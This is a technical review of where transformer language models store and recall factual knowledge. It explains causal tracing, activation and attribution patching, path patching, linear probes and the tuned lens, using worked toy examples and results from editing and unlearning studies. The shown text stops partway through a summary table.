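# Locating factual knowledge across transformer layers and choosing where to intervene

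## What does it mean for a layer to store a fact?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Training on very large collections of text enables it to complete sentences about the world. Given "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", a capable model puts most of its probability on "German". It computes that answer from its weights, the numbers set during training, rather than looking it up in a database. To do this, it passes the prompt through a stack of layers, a few dozen in the models researchers most often study.

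Localisation is the attempt to assign facts to particular layers or smaller components of a model. Interest in it is partly scientific and partly practical. A developer who wants to correct an outdated fact, or to remove private or dangerous knowledge from a finished model, has to pick which weights to change, and a score for each layer looks like a sensible guide. How good a guide it is depends on what people mean when they say a fact is "in layer 12", and they mean at least three different things. Telling these apart takes some knowledge of the transformer, the architecture all the models below share.

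### From prompt to answer

The Merkel prompt is the running example in Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg's *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026). The prompt tests a fact with a subject (Angela Merkel), a relation (mother tongue) and an attribute (German), and the model has to supply the attribute.

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. The name "Pietro Mennea", for instance, comes out as "Piet", "ro", "Men", "nea". A table of embeddings then gives each token a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, with $d$ in the thousands for most current models. From here on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds two things to it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, describe what one layer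 does to the vector at one position as a plain sum:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{after}} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{before}} + \mathbf{a} + \mathbf{m}$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ is the output of the layer's attention part and $\mathbf{m}$ the output of its feed-forward part, the MLP. (The formula leaves out some normalisation steps.) Layers only add, so whatever an early layer puts into the vector stays there until a later layer cancels it. This matters a good deal for localisation, because the vector after layer 12 contains the contributions of layers 1 to 12 together.

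Attention is the only part that moves information from one position to another. Each layer has several attention heads. At every position, a head computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, then adds up transformed copies of the vectors at those positions in proportion to the weights. Information can therefore move from "mother tongue" and "Angela" to "Merkel", and from "Merkel" to the final token "is", but not from "is" back to the name. The MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry and compresses the result back to $d$ numbers. The expanded vector is typically four times as long as the original, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

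After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-J, the models of 2019 and 2021 on which much of this research began, have about 50,000 tokens to choose from. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

So "German" has to show up in the vector at "is", although the tokens that identify the person come earlier. Any account of recall has to explain where "German" enters the computation and how it reaches "is".

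### The MLP as a key-value memory

MLPs hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. The most influential proposal for what they do with them comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out constant terms, an MLP computes

$$\mathbf{m} = W_2\, f(W_1\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i f(\mathbf{k}_i\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

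where $f$ is a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Row $i$ of the matrix $W_1$ is a key, $\mathbf{k}_i$. Column $i$ of $W_2$ is the matching value, $\mathbf{v}_i$, and the pair makes up one neuron. The product $\mathbf{k}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is large when the incoming vector fits the key's pattern, and the neuron then adds its value to the residual stream in proportion to the fit.

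Suppose the residual stream has only four entries, standing for "Merkel", "Gates", "German" and "English". The vector at the end of the name is $\mathbf{x} = (0.9, 0.2, 0, 0)$, which is mostly Merkel with a little noise. An MLP with two neurons, A and B, does the following.

| Neuron | Key | Match with x | After ReLU | Value | Adds to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1, 0, 0) | 1.6 | 1.6 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1.6, 0) |
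| B | (−1, 2, 0, 0) | −0.5 | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | nothing |

The vector is now (0.9, 0.2, 1.6, 0). If its last two entries reach the end of the prompt and are used there as the logits of "German" and "English", the only candidates, the model gives "German" a probability of $e^{1.6}/(e^{1.6}+1)$, or about 83%. For a prompt about Bill Gates, with $\mathbf{x} = (0.2, 0.9, 0, 0)$, neuron A does not activate and neuron B produces "English".

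The evidence that real MLPs resemble this came from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer. The researchers sampled 160 keys, found the 25 training snippets that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Some patterns were superficial (a key in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes") and others concerned meaning (a key in layer 16 responded to text about television shows). Superficial patterns were more common up to around layer 10, and patterns of meaning were more common after that.

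The evidence from the values is weaker. The researchers converted each value into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether the top token was the one that came next in the corresponding key's best-matching snippet. In layers 1 to 10 this almost never happened. From layer 11 the rate rose to 3.5%, far above the chance rate of 0.0004%, but the great majority of values still failed this test. The researchers raise the possibility that lower layers may encode their output in a different form, so that converting it to vocabulary tokens does not work there.

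Neurons also act in combination. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the top token of the layer's combined output differed from the top token of every individual neuron in it. Superposition may be part of the reason. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes it as the finding that models represent far more features than they have neurons, so that one feature is spread over many neurons. The arithmetic of an MLP can fairly be called "memory", but this doesn't mean that any single neuron stores the fact of Merkel's mother tongue.

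Most current models use gated MLPs, which compute $B((A\mathbf{x}) \odot \sigma(G\mathbf{x}))$ in the notation of *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each neuron's activation is the product of two matches with the input, rather than a single match as in the older design. The last matrix, $B$, still contributes one value column per neuron, so the key-value description also applies here.

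"Key" also has a second meaning in papers on editing. In *MuEdit* (2026), for example, the key is the whole vector of activations inside the MLP, $\mathbf{k} = f(W_1\mathbf{x})$, and the value is the whole output, $W_2\mathbf{k}$. On this reading, $W_2$ is roughly a sum over facts, $\sum_j \mathbf{v}_j\mathbf{k}_j^{\top}$. If the keys of different facts have length one and are nearly perpendicular, multiplying the sum by $\mathbf{k}_j$ returns approximately $\mathbf{v}_j$. Adding another term of the same form then changes what one subject retrieves, with little effect on the others. ROME and MEMIT, two widely used editing methods, build on this idea.

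### From the name to the answer

The standard account of recall has three stages. In the Merkel prompt, early attention heads first bring information about "Angela" to the position of "Merkel", so that the vector there represents the person and not just a surname. In the second stage, fact lookup, MLPs add what the model has learned about her to that vector, including German, politics and much else. In the third, attribute extraction, attention heads in higher layers extract "German" from the enriched vector. They do this at the final token, which has already received information about "mother tongue".

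Two 2023 studies established most of this. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) concentrated on the first two stages. They examined how Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, recalls which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes plays, given the athlete's name. For two-token names, they narrowed the mechanism to two attention layers, which bring information about the first name to the surname, and five MLP layers, after which a linear readout recovered the sport. They then tried to explain how the neurons in those five layers perform the lookup but, by their own account, largely failed. They could not attribute the lookup to particular neurons or even to a single layer.

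Geva and colleagues studied GPT-2 and GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly. To measure fact lookup, they converted the vector at the subject's last token into a ranking of the vocabulary and calculated the share of the top 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia passages about that subject, excluding common words. The share rose through the layers to almost 50%. For "Iron Man", the tokens near the top of the ranking at layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Setting the output of the early MLPs to zero, ten layers at a time, cut the share by about 88% on average, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%.

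The extraction experiments blocked the final token from attending to chosen positions over a window of neighbouring layers. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other positions lowered it by 35% to 45%, and the sensitive layers came earlier, which shows that information about the relation reaches the final token before information about the subject. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the eventual answer was the top-ranked token in at least one attention sublayer's update to the final token, compared with 31.3% for MLP sublayers. The answer's average rank in the subject's vector at that point was about 1,000, so the attention heads were not just passing on a word that already stood out.

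This study found that attention heads can also encode facts, although people often cite it for the view that MLPs store them. In 30.2% of the successful extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, an attention head's weights encoded the link from subject to attribute. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that their methods have limits. Interpreting a vector by projecting it onto the output vocabulary is an approximation, and it is least accurate in early layers. Blocking attention in one range of layers also doesn't remove information that already moved between positions in earlier layers.

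Work from 2026 keeps the stages in the same order. Hochman and colleagues restate all three for two open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and find that lookup ends early. On average, the subject's vector needs no further processing after layer 4.6 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen. In *Relation Before Entity* (2026), experiments on four architectures and eight families of prompts show that the relation begins to affect the output at the final token in middle layers, while the subject does so only in late layers. The two kinds of information are also surprisingly separable. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work that isolated the relation at the final token and transplanted it into other prompts.

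The idea of a single route has less support. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda's *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) described several mechanisms whose contributions add up to the answer. For facts that depend on a date, *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) traces one route through heads that read the subject's vector and another in which upper-layer MLPs directly promote the right answer. The roles of MLPs and attention may also differ between model families. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early MLPs are key in GPT-type models, while in Qwen-type models the associations lie more in attention. Hochman and colleagues call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading".

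### Loss, gradients and the facts to remove

Some methods of scoring layers use activations, the vectors that a prompt produces inside the model. Others use gradients, which are computed from a loss. For a single answer, the loss is $L = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct token. The loss is zero when $p = 1$ and grows as $p$ falls. In the two-neuron example, $L = -\ln 0.83 \approx 0.18$. For a longer text, the loss is the sum or average of this quantity over all the tokens, and training changes the weights to reduce it.

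The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes when each weight changes slightly. For a value column, it is the neuron's activation multiplied by a signal passed back from the output. For the "German" entry in the value of neuron A, the activation is 1.6 and the signal is $0.83 - 1 = -0.17$, so the gradient is about −0.27, and raising that entry would lower the loss. Every weight of neuron B has a gradient of zero because B was inactive on this prompt. A large gradient means the answer is currently sensitive to that weight, so it is a plausible sign of where a fact is stored. Knowledge density, a layer's share of the total gradient magnitude from the facts to be removed, relies on this sign.

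Knowledge editing changes a model's weights from $\theta$ to $\theta + \Delta\theta$ so that a factual prompt gets a new answer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) express the usual goal as maximising the probability of a chosen false object given the prompt, such as "French" for a prompt about Angela Merkel's language. A good edit should also hold for paraphrases of the prompt and leave answers about similar subjects unchanged, so the model should not start answering "French" for Helmut Kohl. The study treats erasure as a separate problem, where the goal is to minimise the probability of the true object.

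Unlearning aims to remove specified knowledge from a model while preserving its other abilities, so a low probability on one prompt is not enough. Researchers supply a forget set, which contains examples of the knowledge to be removed, and a retain set, which represents what the model should keep. A basic recipe adjusts the weights to minimize $-L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}$, which raises the loss on the forget set and holds it down on the retain set, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. A model that does well on this objective can still hold the knowledge. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) cites experiments by Patil and colleagues (2024), who recovered supposedly deleted facts from a model's hidden states or by rephrasing the question.

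### Three meanings of "the fact is in layer 12"

Saying that layer 12 stores a fact can mean that its weights hold the association between Merkel and German, that the vectors leaving it carry the information that the answer is German, or that changing its weights changes the answer. These claims about storage, activations and intervention need different kinds of evidence. Causal tracing, which corrupts the subject of a prompt and restores one clean activation at a time, provides evidence about activations. Editing a layer and checking the output provides evidence about intervention. The storage claim is the hardest to establish because it requires showing that the link between subject and attribute comes from the layer's weights alone.

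We can distinguish the claims with a slightly larger version of the toy model. It has three layers, with neurons A and B in layer 1. The MLP in layer 2 adds nothing for now, and an attention head in layer 3 copies the "German" and "English" entries from the name to the final token. The model assigns "German" 83% probability, as before.

Layer 2's output at the name is (0.9, 0.2, 1.6, 0), so its activations carry the fact, and copying that vector into a run about Bill Gates would make the model give his mother tongue as German. Layer 2's weights hold nothing about Merkel, but an edit there can still change the answer. Suppose we add one neuron to the layer, with the same key as A and the value (0, 0, −1, 2). For Merkel, this neuron adds (0, 0, −1.6, 3.2), which cancels "German" and puts 96% of the probability on "English". Prompts about Gates do not activate it. Neuron A is unchanged in layer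 1, so deleting the new neuron brings "German" back. Real edits seem to behave similarly. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* cites a result by Holmov and colleagues (2026) in which masking fewer than 10% of the edited weights reversed more than 70% of ROME and MEMIT edits not used to find the mask.

A layer can also store an association even though deleting it from that layer leaves the answer unchanged. Suppose we remove the edit and give layer 2 a backup neuron with key (2, −1, −1.5, 0) and value (0, 0, 1, 0). In the intact model, its match with the incoming vector is 1.6 − 2.4 = −0.8, so it stays inactive and its gradient is zero. If we then delete A from layer 1, the "German" entry drops to 0, the match rises to 1.6, and the backup adds exactly what A used to add. The answer is still "German" at 83%. An experimenter who looked only at the answer would wrongly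 conclude that layer 1 was irrelevant, and one who ranked layers by gradient would overlook the backup. Real models show behaviour of this kind, called self-repair or the hydra effect, in which idle components take over the contribution of one that an experimenter disables.

A network can learn to store facts in one component while relying on another to recall them. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on random facts that linked each subject to one attribute per relation. Each subject's embedding came to hold all of its attributes, superimposed in one vector, and the MLP learned only to select the attribute for the given relation. The researchers then froze the MLP and gave the subjects new embeddings that encoded an entirely new set of facts. The MLP handled these without further training, which it could not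 have done if it worked by storing the old facts. Damaging the MLP would presumably still ruin recall, so an observer might wrongly conclude that the facts were stored there. The setting is synthetic, with one token per subject, and the tests on pretrained language models are preliminary. For names of several tokens, the researchers expect any such structure to form in intermediate layers, but it remains unclear which weights would produce it.

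Hase and colleagues make the same distinction between activations and intervention for pretrained models. Causal tracing identifies where a forward pass carries factual information, whereas the question in editing is where changing the weights works best. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers have contributed, and summarize the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They also see a difficulty with this idea, because swapping layers badly damages a model, which suggests that the depth at which information enters the residual stream should matter. An edit also affects later layers because, as *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) notes in describing MEMIT, changing an earlier MLP changes the activations that reach every MLP above it.

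## How do activations show where a fact is recalled?

Most claims about where a model recalls a fact come from activation patching. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy an activation from one run into the other, and measure how much the answer changes. If copying one vector restores the answer "Seattle" in a run that no longer produced it, that vector carries enough information to produce the answer. Other methods try to read the fact from the activations without changing the computation. Each method gives a score for every layer, and the scores can differ considerably between methods for the same model.

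### Causal tracing step by step

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that uses three runs. In the first, clean run, the model processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the researchers save the vector at every token and layer. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings. This hides which landmark the prompt is about, so "Seattle" loses most of its probability. The third run starts from the same noisy embeddings, but the researchers replace the vector at one token and one layer with the saved clean one. The model then computes the later layers from this mix of clean and noisy vectors.

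The indirect effect of the restored vector is the gain in the answer's probability between the second run and the third. Hase and colleagues divide this gain by the total loss, which makes prompts easier to compare:

$$\text{fractional effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

For the Space Needle prompt, Meng and colleagues report that "Seattle" has a clean probability of 0.923 and a noised probability of 0.001. If restoring a vector raised the noised probability to 0.5, the fractional effect would be (0.5 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001), or about 0.54. A value of 0 means the restoration had no effect, and a value of 1 means it fully recovered the clean probability. Repeating the restoration run for every token and layer gives a grid of effects. A ten-token prompt in a 48-layer model needs 480 runs for each sample of noise, and they used ten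 samples per prompt.

The score depends heavily on which vector the researchers restore. Restoring the residual stream after layer 15 brings back the contributions of all layers through layer 15, whereas restoring only the output of that layer's MLP brings back one addition and leaves the rest of the vector noisy. A residual stream vector can therefore score high at a layer that contributed nothing, as it would at layer 2 of the toy model in the previous section. Restoring the last layer's vector at the final token always recovers the clean answer, which guarantees a high score, because the model computes its output from that vector.

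### The 2022 results on GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, completed correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.47% in the noised ones, a loss of about 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one residual stream vector at a time recovered much of this loss at two sites. One was the last layers at the final token, where a large effect is unsurprising. The other, a new finding, was the middle layers at the last token of the subject. The average effect there peaked at 8.7 points at layer 15 (counting from 0), nearly half of the loss.

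The researchers then restored MLP and attention outputs separately. At the subject's last token, the effect of restoring MLP outputs peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the final token, where restoring its outputs around layer 32 raised the answer's probability to 16.5%.

A further experiment tested whether the MLPs carried the effect at the subject. The researchers restored a clean residual stream vector but froze the MLPs at that token at their values from the noised run, so they could not respond to the restored information. Restorations in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers largely kept it. Freezing attention produced no such change. This is better evidence than the peak that MLPs look up the fact. It suggests that the vector in the lowest layers identifies the subject but needs the MLPs above to add the attribute,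 and that the vector in higher layers already includes it.

From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall a subject's properties at its last token and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well, and based the editing method ROME on this hypothesis.

The averages hide considerable variation between facts. When chosen separately for each prompt, the best run of MLP layers raised the answer's probability to 23.6% on average, close to the clean 27.0%. The best fixed location for all prompts raised it to only 15.0%. Picking the highest of many noisy values inflates the first figure somewhat, but the gap also suggests that the decisive layers and tokens differ from fact to fact. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", not the end of the name.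 Recalling where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters did not depend on "Electric" either. Two larger models, GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, gave similar results, except that attention in the first layers had a more visible effect at the subject's last token.

### Several layers at a time

Each MLP figure above measures the effect of restoring the MLP outputs of ten adjacent layers together, plotted near the middle of that window. Meng and colleagues used windows because restoring one MLP output at a time had negligible effects, which they took as a sign that information builds up across layers. The MLP peak "at layer 17" is therefore the joint effect of layers 13 to 22.

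Restoring several layers together gives a stronger signal but makes the location less precise. Suppose only layer 15 mattered. Five-layer windows centred on layers 13 through 17 would all include it and show the full effect, so the plot would have a plateau five layers wide. The width of a peak in a tracing plot therefore depends partly on the window size the researcher chose.

The height of the peak also depends on how many layers are restored at once. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) restored neighbouring MLP layers of GPT-2 XL jointly and compared the effect with the sum of the layers' individual effects. The joint peak was 1.40 times the summed peak for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The single-layer results had only a weak peak, at layer 15. Zhang and Nanda suggest that a restored window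 may stop corrupted information from flowing through the layers inside it, or that several layers may together perform a step that none of them can perform alone. In either case, the score measures the effect of the whole window and should not be assigned to its middle layer. They recommend restoring single layers first and using windows only when the individual effects are small.

### Noise, replacement and the choice of metric

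The noise is also a problem because it gives the model embeddings unlike any it received in training. The main alternative is to replace the subject with a similar one, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". Zhang and Nanda built 145 such pairs and traced them with both methods. In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, while replacement produced one that was hardly visible. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise.

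They suspect that noise disrupts more than the information about the subject. Their evidence comes from another task, in which GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads normally put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Replacing a name kept this pattern and switched the two people, but noise split the heads' attention between them, at 0.26 and 0.21. This support is tentative because the model is small and the task involves no stored fact, and the authors do not dismiss results obtained with noise. On some arithmetic prompts in GPT-J, replacement gave the sharper peak. Replacement also measures something narrower. Because the Colosseum prompt is still about a famous building in a European capital, a restored vector only has to supply what distinguishes the two landmarks.

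The choice of metric also affects where the fact appears to be located. One can track the logit difference, which is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", instead of the probability of "Paris". Zhang and Nanda summed the MLP effects over all layers and divided the total at the subject's last token by the total at its middle tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
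|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise and logit difference, the middle tokens have the larger total. The importance of the subject's last token in the 2022 account therefore depends partly on measuring probability. Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. In the Space Needle example, "Seattle" has a probability of 0.001 in the noised run, so restoring even a very harmful vector can lower it by at most 0.001. Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference because it has no such floor.

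### Tracing newer models

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* repeated causal tracing on 17 models, with 100 correctly completed facts for each. Restoration pointed to early MLPs in most GPT and LLaMA models and to early attention layers in Qwen2.5 and in DeepSeek models derived from it. Follow-up tests gave conflicting results about the role of early attention. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, freezing the attention layer where the effect was most concentrated reduced the restoration effect by only 8.25%, while freezing the corresponding MLP layer reduced it by 83.55%. But in a third test, adapted from an experiment in which Geva and colleagues silenced several layers at once, blocking early attention substantially reduced the share of top-ranked tokens related to the subject.

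The study relies on the third test and suggests that information takes other routes around a frozen attention layer. But attention in early layers also carries information from the first tokens of a name to its last token. If the outputs of these layers mainly identify the subject, restoring or blocking them would change the answer even in a model that stores all its facts in MLPs. None of the three tests rules this out. The results also don't divide cleanly by model family. The 3-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.2 responded to blocking early attention much as the Qwen models did, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results.

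Causal tracing can show that a vector carries enough information to restore an answer, and freezing experiments can show which later components the restoration needs. Neither method shows that a given layer's weights contain the link between subject and attribute. A small effect at one layer doesn't show that its weights lack the link either, since they may hold part of an association that has a visible effect only in combination with other layers.

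### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate forward pass for every activation it tests. This is affordable for a few dozen layers but not for neurons. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens involves 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a large model from DeepMind. Attribution patching replaces all of these runs with an estimate. It usually works in the opposite direction from causal tracing, by estimating what would happen if an activation from the corrupted prompt were inserted into the clean run:

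$$\hat I(n) = \big(n(x_{\text{corrupt}}) - n(x_{\text{clean}})\big)^{\top}\;\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}\bigg|_{x_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $n(x)$ is the activation of component $n$ on prompt $x$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the quantity of interest, such as the loss or the logit difference. The first factor is the size of the change in activation, and the second is the rate at which $\mathcal{L}$ responds to it. This is a first-order Taylor approximation, so it treats the rest of the model as linear. Two forward passes compute the activations and one backward pass computes the gradients, which is enough to estimate the effect of every component at once.

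The toy model shows how far off the estimate can be. Neuron A has an activation of 1.6 on the Merkel prompt and 0 on the Gates prompt. The gradient of the loss with respect to this activation is −0.17, so the estimated effect of replacing 1.6 with 0 is $-1.6 \times -0.17$, or about 0.27. Making the replacement lowers the probability of "German" to 50% and raises the loss from 0.18 to 0.69, so the true effect is 0.51, almost twice the estimate.

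The error grows as the model becomes more confident. If A had an activation of 8, "German" would start with a probability of 99.97%, where the loss is almost flat. The estimated effect would be about 0.003 and the true effect about 0.69, so attribution patching would almost entirely miss a neuron that the answer depends on completely. In this example, using the logit difference as $\mathcal{L}$ removes the error, because the neuron's effect on the logits is linear.

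Kramár and colleagues found a related failure inside attention. The softmax that turns matches into attention weights is flat when a head already attends almost entirely to one token, so the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of a large change. They therefore recompute the attention weights exactly and approximate only what follows. The estimate can also fail when a component's direct effect on the output and its effect through later layers nearly cancel, because a small error in either can make the estimated total far too small. To reduce this error, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. Even with these corrections, they recommend using attribution patching as a filter and checking the highest-scoring components with exact patching.

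Even an accurate estimate would have the limits of exact patching. With the backup neuron from the previous section in place, exact patching gives A an effect of zero, because the backup restores the answer. Attribution patching still gives A a score of 0.27. This is a better guide to where the fact is held, but only because the gradient does not account for the idle backup's response to the change. Both methods also score activations rather than weights, so a neuron can score high because it passes on a fact that an earlier layer retrieved.

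### Path patching

Replacing an activation changes everything the model computes from it. Path patching isolates the effect along one route through the model. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) developed the method into a general formalism for claims about localisation, but the procedure is easier to follow in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which analysed how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about John and Mary.

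The researcher picks a sender, such as one attention head, and a receiver, such as the residual stream just before the output. The researcher then runs the model on the original prompt, but takes the sender's output from a corrupted prompt and holds every other attention head at its original value, so that the sender cannot influence the receiver through another head. The researcher saves the receiver's resulting value, then runs the original prompt again and replaces only the receiver's value with the saved one. The resulting change in logit difference measures the importance of the path from sender to receiver.

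The signal may have passed through MLPs, because the procedure recomputes them instead of freezing them. This is reasonable when the task is to copy a name. In factual recall, however, the MLPs are where researchers suspect the lookup happens, so they have to treat MLPs as senders too.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues located factual recall in two steps, using facts from CounterFact, the dataset that Meng and colleagues created. They first looked for attention heads and MLPs that affect the logits directly, and classed these as attribute extraction. They then measured which earlier MLPs affect the answer through those components, and classed these as fact lookup. They used two steps because extraction components serve many facts at once, whereas lookup may be spread thinly over several MLPs. They hypothesised that causal tracing and attribution patching, which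 measure only the effect on the output, may therefore favour extraction, and tested this by choosing layers for editing and unlearning.

Path patching mainly adds information about the order of the components. *The Same But Different* (2024) points out that path patching on its own only identifies important heads. To assemble a full mechanism, researchers have to work backwards from the output, one set of components at a time. An MLP that feeds the extraction heads is a better candidate for storage than an extraction head is. To show that the MLP's weights hold the association, researchers would also have to show that its input vector did not already contain the attribute.

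### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's saved activations, without changing the model. For a vector $\mathbf{x}$ from a given layer, it computes

$$\hat{\mathbf{p}} = \text{softmax}(W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b})$$

with one output per category, and training adjusts only $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$. Guo and colleagues trained such probes to predict an athlete's sport, one of three, from activations at different layers of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3 8B. They took the layers where the probes' accuracy rose rapidly to be the fact lookup layers.

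A rise in probe accuracy from one layer to the next is more informative than the accuracy itself, because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers have added. In the toy model, a probe for Merkel's language succeeds after both layer 1 and layer 2, but only the jump at layer 1 coincides with the lookup. A researcher who picked the layer with the highest accuracy could easily pick one that plays no part in the lookup. Probes also need a small, fixed set of possible answers, which is why Guo and colleagues used path patching for CounterFact, where the answers don't fall into a few categories.

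In a 2021 review that Meng and colleagues cite, Belinkov raised the more basic objection that a probe's success can be unrelated to how the network behaves. A classifier may find information in a vector even if no later layer uses that information. Probes also can't distinguish a layer that retrieves a fact from one that rearranges existing information so that a linear classifier can read it. Accuracy would rise at that layer in both cases, but the layer's weights supply the association only in the first.

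### Reading layers as predictions

The last group of methods turns a layer's vector directly into predicted tokens. The logit lens treats the vector as if it came from the last layer. It applies the model's final normalisation and then the matrix $W_U$ that normally produces the logits. The tuned lens first passes the vector through a correction for that layer, $A_l$ and $\mathbf{b}_l$:

$$\text{LogitLens}(\mathbf{h}_l) = W_U\,\text{Norm}(\mathbf{h}_l)$$

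$$\text{TunedLens}(\mathbf{h}_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l\mathbf{h}_l + \mathbf{b}_l)$$

Researchers train the correction to bring the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows why the correction is needed. On an example text, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, while the tuned lens did.

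The correction is trained to match the model's final output, so it might display an answer before the model has computed it. For example, a matrix with millions of entries might learn that vectors about German politicians tend to lead to "German". In the 2023 study, the features that most influenced the lens's predictions also influenced the model itself, which somewhat reduces this concern.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to factual recall in four open models. They took facts from MQuAKE, a dataset of 9,218 facts, and kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. For each answer token, they recorded the earliest layer at which the lens ranked it as the top prediction. Single-token answers reached this point around layer 15 on average in Pythia-6.9B and around layer 20 in Llama3-8B, both of which have 32 layers. When an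 answer had several tokens, the first token reached it around layer 25 in both models, and later tokens reached it at earlier layers. For three-token answers in Pythia, the averages were about layer 27 for the first token, 20 for the second and 12 for the third.

The authors suggest that the first token of a longer answer needs more layers because the model also has to predict the tokens that follow it. This is plausible, since "New" is only a good first token if "York City" follows. However, the groups contain different facts. Single-token words tend to be common, so some of the difference could come from how familiar the answers are. The samples were also uneven, with 1,397 prompts for single-token answers in Pythia and 409 for the first token of three-token answers.

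Early predictions need some caution. At the first layer of Pythia, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens on ordinary text came from the ten most common tokens in the vocabulary, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. So a token can reach first place as a default guess and later lose it. Gupta and colleagues checked for this by recording the last layer at which an answer crossed each rank threshold, and found a similar pattern. They also retrained the lens with far fewer updates from the most frequent token, but that token still dominated the early layers. Their patching experiment, which does not use the lens, tested multiple-choice questions and sentiment labels, so the exact depths for factual recall depend on the lens alone.

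These depths show when an answer becomes readable at the position where the model has to produce it, but they are weak evidence about which weights supply it. For example, a model could retrieve "Seattle" at the last token of "Space Needle" in layer 6 and move it to the prompt's final token in layer 18. A lens at the final token would not detect the answer before layer 18.

### Early layers or middle layers?

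In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) place the signals of factual recall much earlier, in layers 0 to 6 of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave the model 30 recall prompts, such as "What is the capital of France?", and 30 reasoning prompts. The reasoning prompts included questions that state the facts needed to answer them and puzzles about unfamiliar languages. At the last token of each prompt, they measured the length of the residual stream vector, the size of the MLP outputs and the entropy of attention, which is low when a head concentrates on few tokens. In the early layers, recall prompts produced larger activations and more concentrated attention than reasoning prompts did.

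| Study | Token | What it measures | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Last token of the subject | Gain in the answer's probability from restored MLP outputs | Window around layer 17 of 48 |
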